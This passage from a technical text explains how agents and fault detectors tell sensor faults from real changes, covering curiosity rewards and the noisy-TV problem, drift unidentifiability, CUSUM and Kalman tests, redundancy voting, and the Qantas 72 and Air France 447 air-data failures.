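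Retraining can also change how the agent acts. For example, the CartPole agent whose sensor reads 5 degrees too far to the right could learn to keep the reading at 5 degrees, which holds the pole upright. If someone then repairs the sensor, the same policy holds the pole at a real lean of 5 degrees to the right, and the cart runs to the right-hand end of the track. The original fault caused the same failure in the opposite direction.

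#### Keeping the old data

A designer might try to prevent this by training on old and new readings together. In the tank, an equal mix of readings around 120 and 124 cm averages 122 cm. If the detector keeps its limit of 1.5 cm, it flags both the healthy and the faulty gauge, because each differs from the average by 2 cm.

If the detector also updates its estimate of the normal variation, it becomes too insensitive instead. The standard deviation of the mixture is √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 cm, where 0.5 cm is the gauge's ordinary noise, so a limit of three standard deviations grows from 1.5 cm to about 6.2 cm. The detector no longer flags either gauge, but with a healthy gauge the water would have to rise by more than 8 cm to trigger an alarm.

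The agent could avoid the conflict by keeping a separate model for each condition and switching between them. But it would then need to identify the current condition, which may not be possible from its readings alone.

#### Choosing what to learn from

Another safeguard is to exclude flagged readings from training. The agent would then never learn to treat the 4 cm offset as normal, and readings from the repaired gauge would look normal immediately. But if the water really rose by 4 cm and stayed there, the agent would never adapt to the new level.

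The rule also fails to keep out slow drift, because the detector does not flag it. If the gauge drifts by d cm per reading, the difference between reading and norm settles at d/0.1, or ten times the drift. A drift of 0.1 cm per reading settles at a difference of 1 cm, which is within the limit. After 100 readings the gauge is wrong by 10 cm, but the detector has raised no flag, unless noise triggered one.

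Detectors that retrain continuously face this choice. Witulska, Barszcz and colleagues (2026) present PeriodicCALM, a detector for machines with repeating cycles, such as compressors. It first looks for readings that were rare in past data, then checks whether each one is normal for that point in the machine's cycle. This second step prevents regular bursts of vibration from causing false alarms. The method can adapt to changing signals, but its initial training requires data without anomalies. The detector would treat a fault already present in that data as normal.

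### Exploring: the noisy-TV problem

In many tasks an agent receives a reward only rarely, for example when it reaches the exit of a maze. To encourage exploration in the meantime, designers add an internal reward for surprise:

r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

The external reward rᵉ comes from the task, the internal reward rⁱ from the agent's own calculations, and β sets their balance. A simple choice for the internal reward is the prediction error of a world model:

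rⁱ = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖²

Here, s is the current observation, a is the action, f(s, a) is the predicted next observation and s′ is the actual one. In a new room the model makes large errors, so the agent earns a high reward. As the model learns the room, the reward falls and the agent moves on.

The method fails if the room contains a television that shows random static. No model can predict the next picture, so the reward never runs out and the agent stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Suppose each pixel varies randomly with a variance of 100. Even a perfect model can predict only the average, so its mean squared error stays at 100. A new room might start with an error of 400, but after enough visits its reward falls almost to zero, while the reward from the television stays at 100.

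#### Subtracting the noise

An early remedy comes from Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. "Aleatoric" refers to uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. Their network predicts both the next observation and how far the prediction is likely to be off because of randomness. The agent subtracts this expected noise from its reward:

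rⁱ = (1/D) Σⱼ [(s′ⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − ησ̂ⱼ²]

D is the number of values in the observation, ŝⱼ is the prediction for value j, σ̂ⱼ² is the estimated noise variance of value j, and η sets how much of that variance to subtract. With η = 1, the television's reward falls from 100 to 0 once the network has learned the variance.

Training minimises the squared error divided by the network's noise estimate, σ̂², plus a penalty that grows with log σ̂². The penalty prevents the network from lowering its loss by estimating high noise everywhere. Overestimating the noise raises the penalty by more than it reduces the first term, so the estimate should settle near the true average squared error.

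Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward based on plain prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs, whereas the new reward eventually became equal for both. In simulated rooms where the agent could switch on a television, an agent with the new reward kept exploring, while one rewarded for plain prediction error largely stopped.

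#### Rewarding progress

The noise estimate takes time to learn, and until then the agent may still prefer the television. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward improvement in the model. Let ε be the logarithm of the current model's mean squared error. A second network, g, predicts what this value would have been before the model's latest update. The reward is the difference:

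rⁱ = g(o, a) − ε

Here o is the observation and a is the action. If an update reduces the error in a new room from 400 to 100, the agent receives a reward of log 400 − log 100 ≈ 1.39. In front of the television, the average error is 100 before and after the update, so the average reward is about zero.

Hou and colleagues show that a single direct comparison with the error of a saved old model, though simpler, can be negative even when the model has learned something. Comparing with the expected old error avoids this in their theoretical analysis, which assumes normally distributed noise. In their version of the digit test, the reward for both kinds of pair vanished after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for the method that subtracts noise.

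Hou and colleagues then tested exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent's view became a random photograph when it stood still. Rewarding learning progress led agents to visit the most places in both versions, with averages of 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered observations was slightly ahead, at 1,276 places compared with about 1,269 for learning progress. The second figure is inferred from the overall average in the paper.

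Researchers modified Atari games by adding idle actions that triggered random photographs. The learning-progress method did best in four of six games. Switching on the photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were switched on.

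The test that most resembles a sensor fault used a car in a valley. One action froze the car and replaced its observed position and speed with random numbers, so the readings changed even though the car did not move. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited.

| Internal reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
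| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least under noise, but three of the other methods in the table explored more when there was no noise, so a designer who expects reliable sensors might choose a different reward. Learning progress's small lead over model disagreement under noise is also uncertain, because each method had only five runs.

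#### Why a sensor fault is not just another noisy TV

Hou and colleagues give sensor noise as an example of uncertainty that more data cannot reduce. That is true of random noise, but many faults are regular. A model can learn that a gauge reads 4 cm too high or that a camera has a black patch in one corner. Learning these faults improves its predictions but teaches it nothing about the water or the corridor.

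When the water gauge works properly, its noise has a variance of 0.25. Suppose a fault adds either random noise with a variance of 16 or a constant offset of 4 cm, whose square is also 16. Either fault raises the average squared error to 16.25. The table applies the three reward formulas to these averages, assuming that the model learns the offset in a single update.

| Reward | Fault | When it begins | Just after learning | Later |
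|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Random noise | 16.25 | 16.25 | 16.25 |
| Prediction error | Offset | 16.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minus estimated noise | Random noise | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus estimated noise | Offset | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | Random noise | −4.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | Offset | −4.17 | +4.17 | 0 |

The learning-progress reward is negative at first because the error is suddenly much larger than the second network predicts. With random noise, the reward then returns to zero. With the offset, the agent receives a reward of 4.17 for learning how the gauge is wrong, just as it would for learning about a real change of the same size. Repairing the gauge would start the cycle again, and an intermittent loose connection could restart it repeatedly.

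A faulty sensor also differs from a television in that it moves with the agent. A noisy camera adds roughly the same surprise in every room, so it gives the agent no particular reason to stay in one place, though it can drown out the smaller rewards that would have led the agent somewhere new. If the fault appears only under certain conditions, such as glare near a window or vibration at high speed, the agent can seek out those conditions and get stuck there.

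A stuck camera has the opposite effect. Once the model has learned that the picture never changes, its predictions are perfect and all three rewards fall to about zero. The agent then has no internal reason to explore, even if the scene in front of the camera is changing.

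## What a single sensor cannot settle

An agent that watches a tank through one gauge, like MCAS with its single angle-of-attack sensor, cannot check its readings against another source. Klymenko asks what such an agent can work out about the cause of unexpected readings. The measured quantity may have changed, the sensor may have failed, or the data path may have corrupted the values.

Some faults leave traces that no real change would produce. A working gauge always shows a little noise, so six identical readings in a row suggest it is stuck. An exact copy of an earlier stretch of data suggests a fault in the data path. Offsets and drift leave no such trace, and Klymenko proves that one sensor is not enough to identify them.

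### A step in the water or a step in the gauge

With a healthy data path, a reading y is x + b + n, the water level plus the gauge's bias and noise. At some moment the readings jump by an amount a. There are two possible explanations:

- The water rose, so y = (x + a) + b + n.
- The gauge's zero point moved, so y = x + (b + a) + n.

Both expressions equal x + a + b + n, and the noise has the same distribution in both cases. Every sequence of readings is therefore exactly as likely after a real rise as after an equal step in the bias.

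A test's verdict depends only on the readings, so if a gauge fault and a real rise produce the same readings, the test will return "gauge" equally often for both. If it correctly identifies 90% of gauge faults, it also mistakes 90% of real rises for gauge faults. When the two causes are equally common, it is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. A larger neural network or a longer record would not change this.

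*Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* (2021) notes that one temperature sensor is not enough to distinguish between two or more heat faults, so with a single sensor it aims only to detect that a fault exists.

A lasting increase in inflow can look like a gauge offset, even if a fuller tank drains faster. The faster drainage would make a one-time rise fade, unlike an offset, but continued extra inflow could keep the water high. Suppose any excess above the normal level shrinks by a tenth each minute. An extra inflow worth 0.4 cm a minute then holds the water 4 cm above normal, and once the level has settled, the readings match those of a gauge that reads 4 cm too high.

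Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, proves a similar limit for weather forecasting. Forecasters look for systematic errors in a model by averaging the corrections that new observations make to its forecasts. Bach shows that biased observations also contribute to this average, which does not separate their effect from that of model errors. Even with unbiased observations, some model biases have no detectable effect on the observations if the dynamics are linear, so no method can find them from the observations alone. Nonlinear dynamics can make such biases identifiable because their effect then varies with the state of the system. An accurate model of how the tank drains might help in the same way, but the agent cannot get that model from a gauge it does not trust.

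In Bayesian terms, the readings leave the odds between the two causes where they were:

odds after the readings = odds before × P(readings | water rose) / P(readings | gauge shifted)

If a real rise and a sensor fault would produce steps of equal size, the observed jump is equally probable under either explanation, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. An operator who thought a real rise more likely before the jump has no reason to become more or less confident afterwards.

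*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general definition, proposed by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1979: one part of a model is unidentifiable if, once the other part is known, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about it. It also notes that some learning may still be possible. In the tank, the readings show the size of the jump. If the operator already believes that large jumps usually come from gauges, a large jump makes a gauge fault more likely, but that belief has to come from somewhere other than these readings.

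### Drift and trend

The proof for drift is the same, except that the step a becomes βt, where β is the change per reading and t is the number of readings since the drift began. A gauge that drifts upwards by β per reading produces the same data as water that rises by β per reading, provided the water could physically rise that fast. Drift is usually slow enough to meet this condition.

A manual on ocean temperature and salinity data from the U.S. national ocean-observing system (U.S. IOOS, 2020) warns that automated real-time checks will most likely miss gradual sensor drift.

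Satellites measure sea level with radar, and water vapour in the air delays the signal. The Jason-3 satellite carried a radiometer to measure the vapour and correct for the delay. If the radiometer drifts, the sea appears to rise faster or slower than it does.

*Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the satellite record with the sum of separately measured causes of sea-level rise, including ocean warming and melting ice. Earlier studies had found a growing gap between the two after about 2015. Zheng and colleagues think the radiometer probably drifted, and they replaced its correction with one from climate data records. This lowered the estimated acceleration of sea-level rise over 1993–2023 by 0.15, to 0.83 millimetres per year per decade. The change is smaller than the ±0.49 uncertainty, and it would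 have been hard to justify from the satellite heights alone.

Calibration provides outside information more directly, because a technician exposes the sensor to a known quantity and compares the reading with it. Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues (2025), in *Not all those who drift are lost*, call calibration the only real cure for drift. Their method reduces how often technicians need to calibrate. It uses a sensor's past calibrations to estimate how its offset and sensitivity have changed, then corrects later readings to match. On dissolved-oxygen sensors, it cut the mean squared error by more than 20% on average and by up to 90%. The method assumes that offset and sensitivity change smoothly, so it could miss a sudden shift between calibrations.

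### What a speed limit adds

An agent can identify some bias steps if it knows how fast the measured quantity can change. In Klymenko's simulated tank, the gauge takes one reading a second, and one noise unit is its usual standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The pump can change the level by at most 0.15 noise units per reading, or 0.075 cm a second, so a real rise of 4 cm would take at least 53 seconds. If the readings rise by 4 cm within a few seconds and stay there, a real change in the water level cannot be the cause.

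Noise makes smaller steps harder to judge. Klymenko's method therefore compares the median of the latest five readings with the median of the five before them. The threshold has two parts:

1. Over five readings, the water can move by at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 noise units.
2. The median of five readings has a standard deviation of about 0.56 noise units, and the difference between two such medians has one of about 0.79. Three times that gives a margin of about 2.4.

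The bound is therefore 0.75 + 2.4 = 3.15 noise units, or about 1.6 cm. A change faster than this suggests a gauge fault, while a smaller step could be either a gauge bias or a real movement.

Klymenko's tests show the effect of this bound. The method correctly traced 24% of the tank's bias steps to the gauge when the steps measured 2 noise units, 89% at 4 units and at least 97% at 5 units or more. When Klymenko removed the speed test, which relies on one fact about the pump, the share of bias steps the method attributed correctly in the main benchmark fell from 99.1% to zero.

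A method can flag a gauge as faulty when its reading falls faster than the pump can lower the water. This works only if that limit still holds when something new happens. A burst pipe could lower the water much faster than the pump can, and the method would then report a faulty gauge. A speed limit based on normal operation is least reliable during the events a novelty detector is supposed to find.

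The U.S. IOOS manual describes a test of how fast readings change, with a limit based on recent data. In one version, a temperature reading fails if it differs from the previous one by more than three standard deviations of the past 25 hours. The manual warns that a strict limit causes too many false alarms and a loose one makes the test ineffective. A failed test also does not show which of the two readings is wrong. A reading that fails is flagged as "suspect or of high interest", a label that covers both sensor faults and unusual ocean conditions.

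Conversely, a limit on the sensor can rule out drift as the main cause of a fast change. If a gauge can drift by at most 6 cm a year, drift can explain only about 0.1 cm of a 6 cm rise within a week. *Observability, Identifiability and Sensitivity of Vision-Aided Navigation* (2013) applies this idea to vehicles that navigate by camera and motion sensors. When the sensors' biases can change at unknown rates, the data do not determine the vehicle's path. A bound on those rates narrows the set of paths that fit the data, and a tighter bound narrows it further. Neither kind of limit can identify the source of a slow change that either the sensor or the water could produce.

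### A second channel for the rate of change

Klymenko's remedy for drift is a second channel that measures how fast the water level changes, such as flow meters on the tank's inlet and outlet. Adding up these changes gives an estimate of the level that does not depend on the gauge's zero point.

The gauge reading and the summed changes rise together if the water rises, but the reading moves away from the sum if only the gauge drifts. This gap grows in proportion to time, while the random errors in the sum partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time.

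The gauge in the table drifts by 0.025 cm a second, and each measurement of the rate has a typical error of 0.025 cm. The error value comes from Klymenko's simulation, and the drift is within the range tested there.

| Time since the drift began | Gap caused by drift | Typical error in the summed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 0.6 cm | 0.13 cm |
| 100 seconds | 2.5 cm | 0.25 cm |
| 400 seconds | 10 cm | 0.5 cm |

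In principle, this comparison can reveal any drift, however slow, if the agent waits long enough. In practice, the method moves the summed estimate slightly towards the gauge at every reading, which stops old errors from building up but also makes the estimate follow a drifting gauge. With Klymenko's settings, the gap between the estimate and the gauge levels off at about 199 times the drift per reading. It exceeds the method's threshold of 2.5 noise units only if the gauge drifts faster than about 0.013 noise units a second, or 23 cm an hour. Real gauges usually drift far more slowly as they age.

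The proof also assumes that the rate sensor has no bias. If a flow meter always reads slightly too high, the error adds up over time and creates the same growing gap. The agent then knows that the two channels disagree but not which one is wrong.

*Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) deals with a biased rate sensor in a robot arm. A gyroscope measures how fast each link turns, and its bias changes slowly. The software can estimate this bias only while it also receives the joint's angle, and it stops updating the estimate when the angle is unavailable. Here the position sensor corrects the rate sensor, which is the reverse of Klymenko's arrangement. In both cases, one sensor has to be reliable in the way that the other is not.

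### From an alarm to a verdict

Klymenko's method first detects a change and then looks for its cause. It sets its thresholds using each sensor's first 600 readings, which must be free of faults.

The method uses separate detectors for missing or impossible values, repeated values, outliers and growing noise. To detect changes in level, it uses a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of the level after each reading and predicts the next reading. The method then divides the difference between the actual and predicted readings by the usual size of that difference to get a score z.

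A small but lasting change may never produce a large z. The CUSUM rule, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, therefore adds up the deviations in each direction:

g⁺ₜ = max(0, g⁺ₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

g⁻ₜ = max(0, g⁻ₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k)

The rule raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold H. Klymenko uses k = 0.5 and H = 8. In normal conditions z averages zero, so subtracting k pulls both sums back towards zero. If z averages 1.5, the upper sum grows by about 1 per reading and passes 8 after about nine readings. A detector that flags only single scores above 3 would catch about one in 15 of these readings.

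A higher H means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how he made this trade-off precise in 1971. He fixed a minimum for the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, then looked for the method with the shortest worst-case delay. He proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become rarer, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports George Moustakides's later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. This optimality concerns only how soon CUSUM detects a change. A rise in the water and an equal step in the gauge's bias produce the same values of z, and therefore the same alarm.

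After the first alarm, Klymenko's method collects 40 more readings and works down a list of conditions. The first one that fits gives the verdict. In simplified form, the list is:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Missing, impossible or replayed values | Data path |
| Saturated or stuck readings | Sensor |
| More noise, with little change in level | Sensor |
| A few outliers, with little change in level | Data path |
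| The level changed faster than the process can move | Sensor |
| The level changed, but the rate channel disagrees | Sensor |
| The level changed, and the rate channel agrees | Process |
| The level changed and settled, with no rate channel | Process |
| The level is still moving after 240 readings, with no rate channel | Undetermined |

The method gives different kinds of verdict in the last two rows, although the uncertainty is similar. A small step that settles could come from the water or the gauge, but the method usually attributes it to the process. Klymenko writes that confidently naming a cause in such cases is guessing. By that standard, this attribution is a guess, and "undetermined" would be more accurate for a small step as well.

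### How well the method works

Klymenko tested the method on simulations of the tank and a heated vessel, with 2,942 injected events of 13 types. Some were real changes in the process, and the others were sensor or data-path faults. The method detected 96.3% of the events, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised 0.22 false alarms an hour, or about five a day. It identified the cause of 91.2% of the detected events from one channel and 99.0% with the rate channel.

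The next table shows how often each verdict was correct (precision) and what share of all events with each cause the method detected and correctly identified (recall).

| True cause | Events | Precision, one channel | Recall, one channel | Precision, two channels | Recall, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 664 | 75.4% | 83.0% | 97.3% | 87.5% |
| Sensor | 1,129 | 99.0% | 79.2% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
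| Data path | 1,149 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The 75.4% figure matters most to an agent trying to detect whether the world has changed. It means that, with one channel, about a quarter of the verdicts of real change were wrong.

Nearly all of those errors involved drifting sensors. From one channel, the method traced only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the sensor. It attributed 176 to the process and one to the data path, and left 28 undetermined. With the rate channel, it correctly identified 198 of 213. Drifts account for about four-fifths of all the wrong or undetermined results from one channel, so the overall figure of 91.2% depends heavily on how many drifts the benchmark contains. The figure could be much lower at a plant with ageing sensors and a reliable network.

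The simulated drifts were also unusually fast, at 36 to 144 cm an hour in the tank. Even so, 15 of them triggered no detector, and neither did 46 real changes in the process. Most of these changes were gradual, and the Kalman filter followed them closely enough to keep the deviations small.

Klymenko then injected the same types of event into recordings from eight sensors on a water-circulation rig. These recordings had no rate channel. The method detected 80.8% of 2,040 events, identified the cause of 84.5% of those, and raised 3.6 false alarms an hour. Some signals naturally moved faster than the assumed speed limit, so the method attributed 24 of 112 detected level shifts to the sensor. Two sensors reported values rounded so coarsely that identical readings were normal, so the method switched off its checks for repeated values on those two. Across all eight sensors, it detected only about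 63% of stuck and replayed readings, compared with more than 99% in the simulations.

The same rig also provides recordings of real disturbances, which its operators caused by adjusting valves and pumps. Klymenko's method detected 32 of the 33 disturbances, with a median delay of 15 seconds. A simple detector that compares each reading with recent ones found all 33 but took 35 seconds. Klymenko's method also raised 46 false alarms an hour, or one about every 78 seconds, compared with 11 an hour for the simple detector. Klymenko says this is too many for unattended use and suggests requiring a change to last for a minimum time before it counts.

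The dataset does not label causes, so Klymenko did not score the verdicts on these disturbances. "Process" seems to be the right answer, since the operators changed the flow of water. It was the method's first verdict in 21 of the 32 detected cases.

Klymenko designed both the method and the benchmark, and the injected faults have the same signatures that the detectors look for. Klymenko fixed the settings before the final simulations and ran them on new random data, but this does not show that real faults resemble the simulated ones. The simulated rate channel was immune to every sensor and data-path fault, so the 99.0% is the result for a second channel that never fails. The poor results on drift depend less on these choices, because the proof predicts them for any method that has only one set of readings.

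## Checking a sensor against other sensors and against a model

Klymenko's second channel could reveal that a gauge was drifting because that channel never failed in the simulation. In practice, any sensor can fail, including the one used as a check, so an agent with two conflicting readings still has to work out which one to trust. More sensors can help it decide, and so can a model of how different quantities are related.

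### Two sensors, three sensors and a vote

Two gauges in the same tank should show nearly the same level. If each has noise of 0.5 cm, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 cm. A gap of more than 2.1 cm, or three standard deviations, therefore points to a fault in one of them.

When two water gauges disagree, the difference between their readings doesn't show whether the water level has changed. If one reads 120 cm and the other 124 cm, the water may still be at 120 cm and the second gauge may read 4 cm too high, or the water may have risen by 4 cm while the first gauge was stuck at 120 cm. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, did not even compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors.

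When two gauges disagree, a third can show which one is wrong. If the three readings are 120.1, 119.8 and 124.2 cm, the median is 120.1 cm and the gauge reading 124.2 cm is the odd one out. Even if that gauge read 500 cm, the median would stay at 120.1 cm, while the average would rise to about 247 cm.

The vote works only if at most one of the three gauges has failed. If two gauges read 4 cm too high, the median is wrong and the agent flags the healthy gauge as faulty. A vote among five gauges still works when two are faulty, and in general, tolerating f faulty gauges requires 2f + 1 gauges in total.

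### Predicting one reading from another

Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate sensor with a model that predicts one reading from others. Suppose the tank has a level gauge, a pressure sensor at the bottom and a flow meter on the outlet. Each centimetre of fresh water adds about 0.098 kilopascals of pressure, so software can convert pressure into level. It can do the same with the outflow, which grows with the square root of the level. If 60 litres a minute flow out at 120 cm, a flow of q litres a minute implies a level of

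h = 120 × (q/60)²

A reading of 61 litres a minute implies a level of about 124 cm. The software now has three estimates of the level and can calculate three residuals, one for each pair. The figures in the table are invented and leave out noise.

| What happened | Gauge | Level from pressure | Level from outflow | Gauge − pressure | Gauge − outflow | Pressure − outflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
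| Nothing | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The gauge reads too high | 124 | 120 | 120 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| The pressure sensor reads too high | 120 | 124 | 120 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| The flow meter reads too high | 120 | 120 | 124 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| The water rose | 124 | 124 | 124 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brine replaced the water | 120 | 124 | 120 | −4 | 0 | +4 |

A faulty sensor disturbs the two residuals that include it and leaves the third at zero. When the water rises, all three estimates change but the residuals stay at zero. An agent that looks for changes in the world should report the second pattern.

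Real residuals are noisy, so each needs a threshold. A small fault may push one residual over its threshold but not the other, which produces a pattern that matches no row. The agent then has to collect more readings before it can name a cause.

The last row shows a more serious problem. Brine that is 3.3% denser than fresh water presses harder on the bottom of the tank, and the residuals look exactly as if the pressure sensor had failed. A partly blocked outlet would likewise look like a flow meter that reads too low. In both cases the sensors work, but the world has changed in a way that makes the model wrong.

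### The innovation test

These comparisons use only the current readings. A Kalman filter's prediction also draws on earlier ones, and the innovation is the difference between the new readings and that prediction. Klymenko's score z is the innovation of a single gauge divided by its usual size, and the general test for several sensors works as follows:

1. The filter predicts the state x̂, here the water level, and the covariance P of its prediction error.
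2. It converts the state into expected readings, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings y to get the innovation, ν = y − Hx̂.
3. It calculates how much the innovation should vary, S = HPHᵀ + R, where R is the covariance of the sensor noise.
4. It calculates the normalised squared innovation, d = νᵀS⁻¹ν, and flags the readings if d exceeds a threshold.

This is the Mahalanobis distance with the filter's prediction in place of the average of past inputs. If the model is correct and the errors are normally distributed, d follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. The threshold that accepts 99% of healthy readings is 6.63 for one reading, 9.21 for two and 11.34 for three.

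Suppose the filter predicts a level of 120 cm with a variance P of 0.11, and the gauge's noise has a variance R of 0.25. Then S = 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36. A reading of 120.9 cm gives d = 0.9²/0.36 = 2.25 and passes, while a reading of 124 cm gives d = 4²/0.36 ≈ 44 and fails.

With two sensors, the test also accounts for how their innovations should vary together. If the pressure sensor measures the level with the same noise variance as the gauge, S has 0.36 on its diagonal and 0.11 elsewhere. The off-diagonal entries are positive because an error in the filter's prediction shifts both innovations in the same direction.

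| Gauge innovation | Pressure innovation | d for each reading alone (limit 6.63) | d for both together (limit 9.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 6.1 |
| +1.2 | −1.2 | 4.0 and 4.0 | 11.5 |
| +4 | 0 | 44.4 and 0 | 49.0 |
| +4 | +4 | 44.4 and 44.4 | 68.1 |

In the second row, each reading passes alone but the pair fails, because the two innovations have opposite signs, which a wrong prediction cannot cause. The last two rows both fail by a wide margin, although one suggests a faulty gauge and the other a sudden rise in the water. The score d shows that something does not fit, but the agent has to look at the separate innovations to find out what.

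### Ignoring a reading, trusting it less or correcting it

A filter that rejects a reading continues with its own prediction, which becomes less certain over time. If the variance P in the example grows by 0.034 at each step, a steady reading of 124 cm fails the test about 60 times. By then S is large enough for the same reading to pass, and the filter moves its estimate about 90% of the way to 124 cm. At one reading a second, the agent responds a minute late if the water really rose. If the gauge is at fault, the agent now accepts a false level without any new evidence that the gauge is right.

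The filter can instead give the sensor less weight by raising R. The estimate moves by a fraction P/(P + R) of a single gauge's innovation, about 31% in the example. If R rises from 0.25 to 25, the fraction drops to 0.4%, and an innovation of 4 cm moves the estimate by less than 0.02 cm instead of 1.2 cm. This suits a gauge that has become noisy, but it works less well for a constant offset, because the errors all point the same way and keep pulling the estimate towards the false level.

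If the fault is an offset, the filter can estimate the bias as an extra unknown along with the level. It cannot separate the two using the gauge alone, but it can with the help of an unbiased pressure sensor. The average difference between the two sensors' readings estimates the bias, with a typical error of 0.71/√50 ≈ 0.1 cm after 50 pairs. The agent can then subtract the bias and keep using the gauge. If both sensors may be biased, the agent can estimate only the difference between their biases from the readings.

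All these responses can hide a real change if the model is out of date. Suppose the plant installs a stronger pump, and the water rises by 4 cm within seconds. A filter built for the old pump rejects the correct readings from both the gauge and the pressure sensor. If the filter can also assign a bias to each sensor, it can attribute the rise to two biases of 4 cm and continue to report 120 cm. So when sensors that work on different principles depart from the model in the same way, the agent should suspect the model before the sensors.

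### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the aircraft compared three angle-of-attack values and still accepted a false one.

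The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three units that processed air data and sent it to the flight control computers. Two minutes before the nose dropped, one unit began to send short spikes of false data and marked the angle-of-attack spikes as valid. In many cases, it had labelled the value of one quantity as another. The fault was in the data path, and investigators never found what triggered it.

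The flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. Under normal conditions, they used the average of values 1 and 2 and limited how fast it could change. They also had three rules for errors:

- If value 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If any value strayed too far from the median for more than 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
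- When the hold ended, they accepted the current average for one sample, without comparing the three values or limiting the change.

These rules could handle a lasting error, because the computers rejected the unit before the hold ended. They could also handle a single short spike, which ended before the hold did. But they failed if one short spike started the hold and another was present 1.2 seconds later. The next table is based on Airbus's simulation of the first drop, in which the correct angle was about 2.3°.

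| Time since the first spike began | Value 1 | What the computers did | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | Averaged values 1 and 2 | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | Spike | Started the hold | 2.3° |
| Under 1 second | 2.3° | Continued the hold, as the spike was too short for rejection | 2.3° |
| Just before 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | Continued the hold | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | Accepted the average without a check | 26° |
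| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° | Limited how fast the average could fall | Falling slowly from 26° |

The angle of 26° is roughly the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and moved the elevators by 10° to lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

The median of the three values would have stayed near 2.3°. Airbus had avoided the median because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When air flows past the aircraft at a sideways angle, both right-hand values can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. In a similar case on a test flight in December 1991, the computers rejected the correct value from one side because two values from the other side were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the software to deal with such errors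 and added the 1.2-second hold, but the change made the aircraft vulnerable to errors from a single sensor.

The aircraft also wrongly reported faults in its flight control computers. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and their results disagreed because they sampled the spikes at slightly different times. Another computer took over, received the same false data and lowered the nose again less than three minutes after the first drop. The crew received no message identifying the false air data before either drop. By the time the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had issued a new procedure, and the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds.

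The ATSB found no other case of such a coincidence of spikes in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The same unit had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. A filter can therefore block nearly all of a sensor's false values and still fail when two of them coincide in this way.

Airbus removed the hold and added a check that rejects a unit if its values oscillate. The ATSB also mentions that comparing angle of attack with pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, could have reduced the problem. This comparison would have been a form of analytical redundancy. In steady level flight the two angles are about equal, so a jump in angle of attack to 50.6° while the nose stayed still would have been implausible.

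### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. This aircraft was also an A330, but the initial fault affected all three of its airspeed measurements. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft uses to calculate its speed. The probes are heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can enter faster than the heaters melt them. The measured pressure then drops, usually for one or two minutes, and the indicated speed drops with it.

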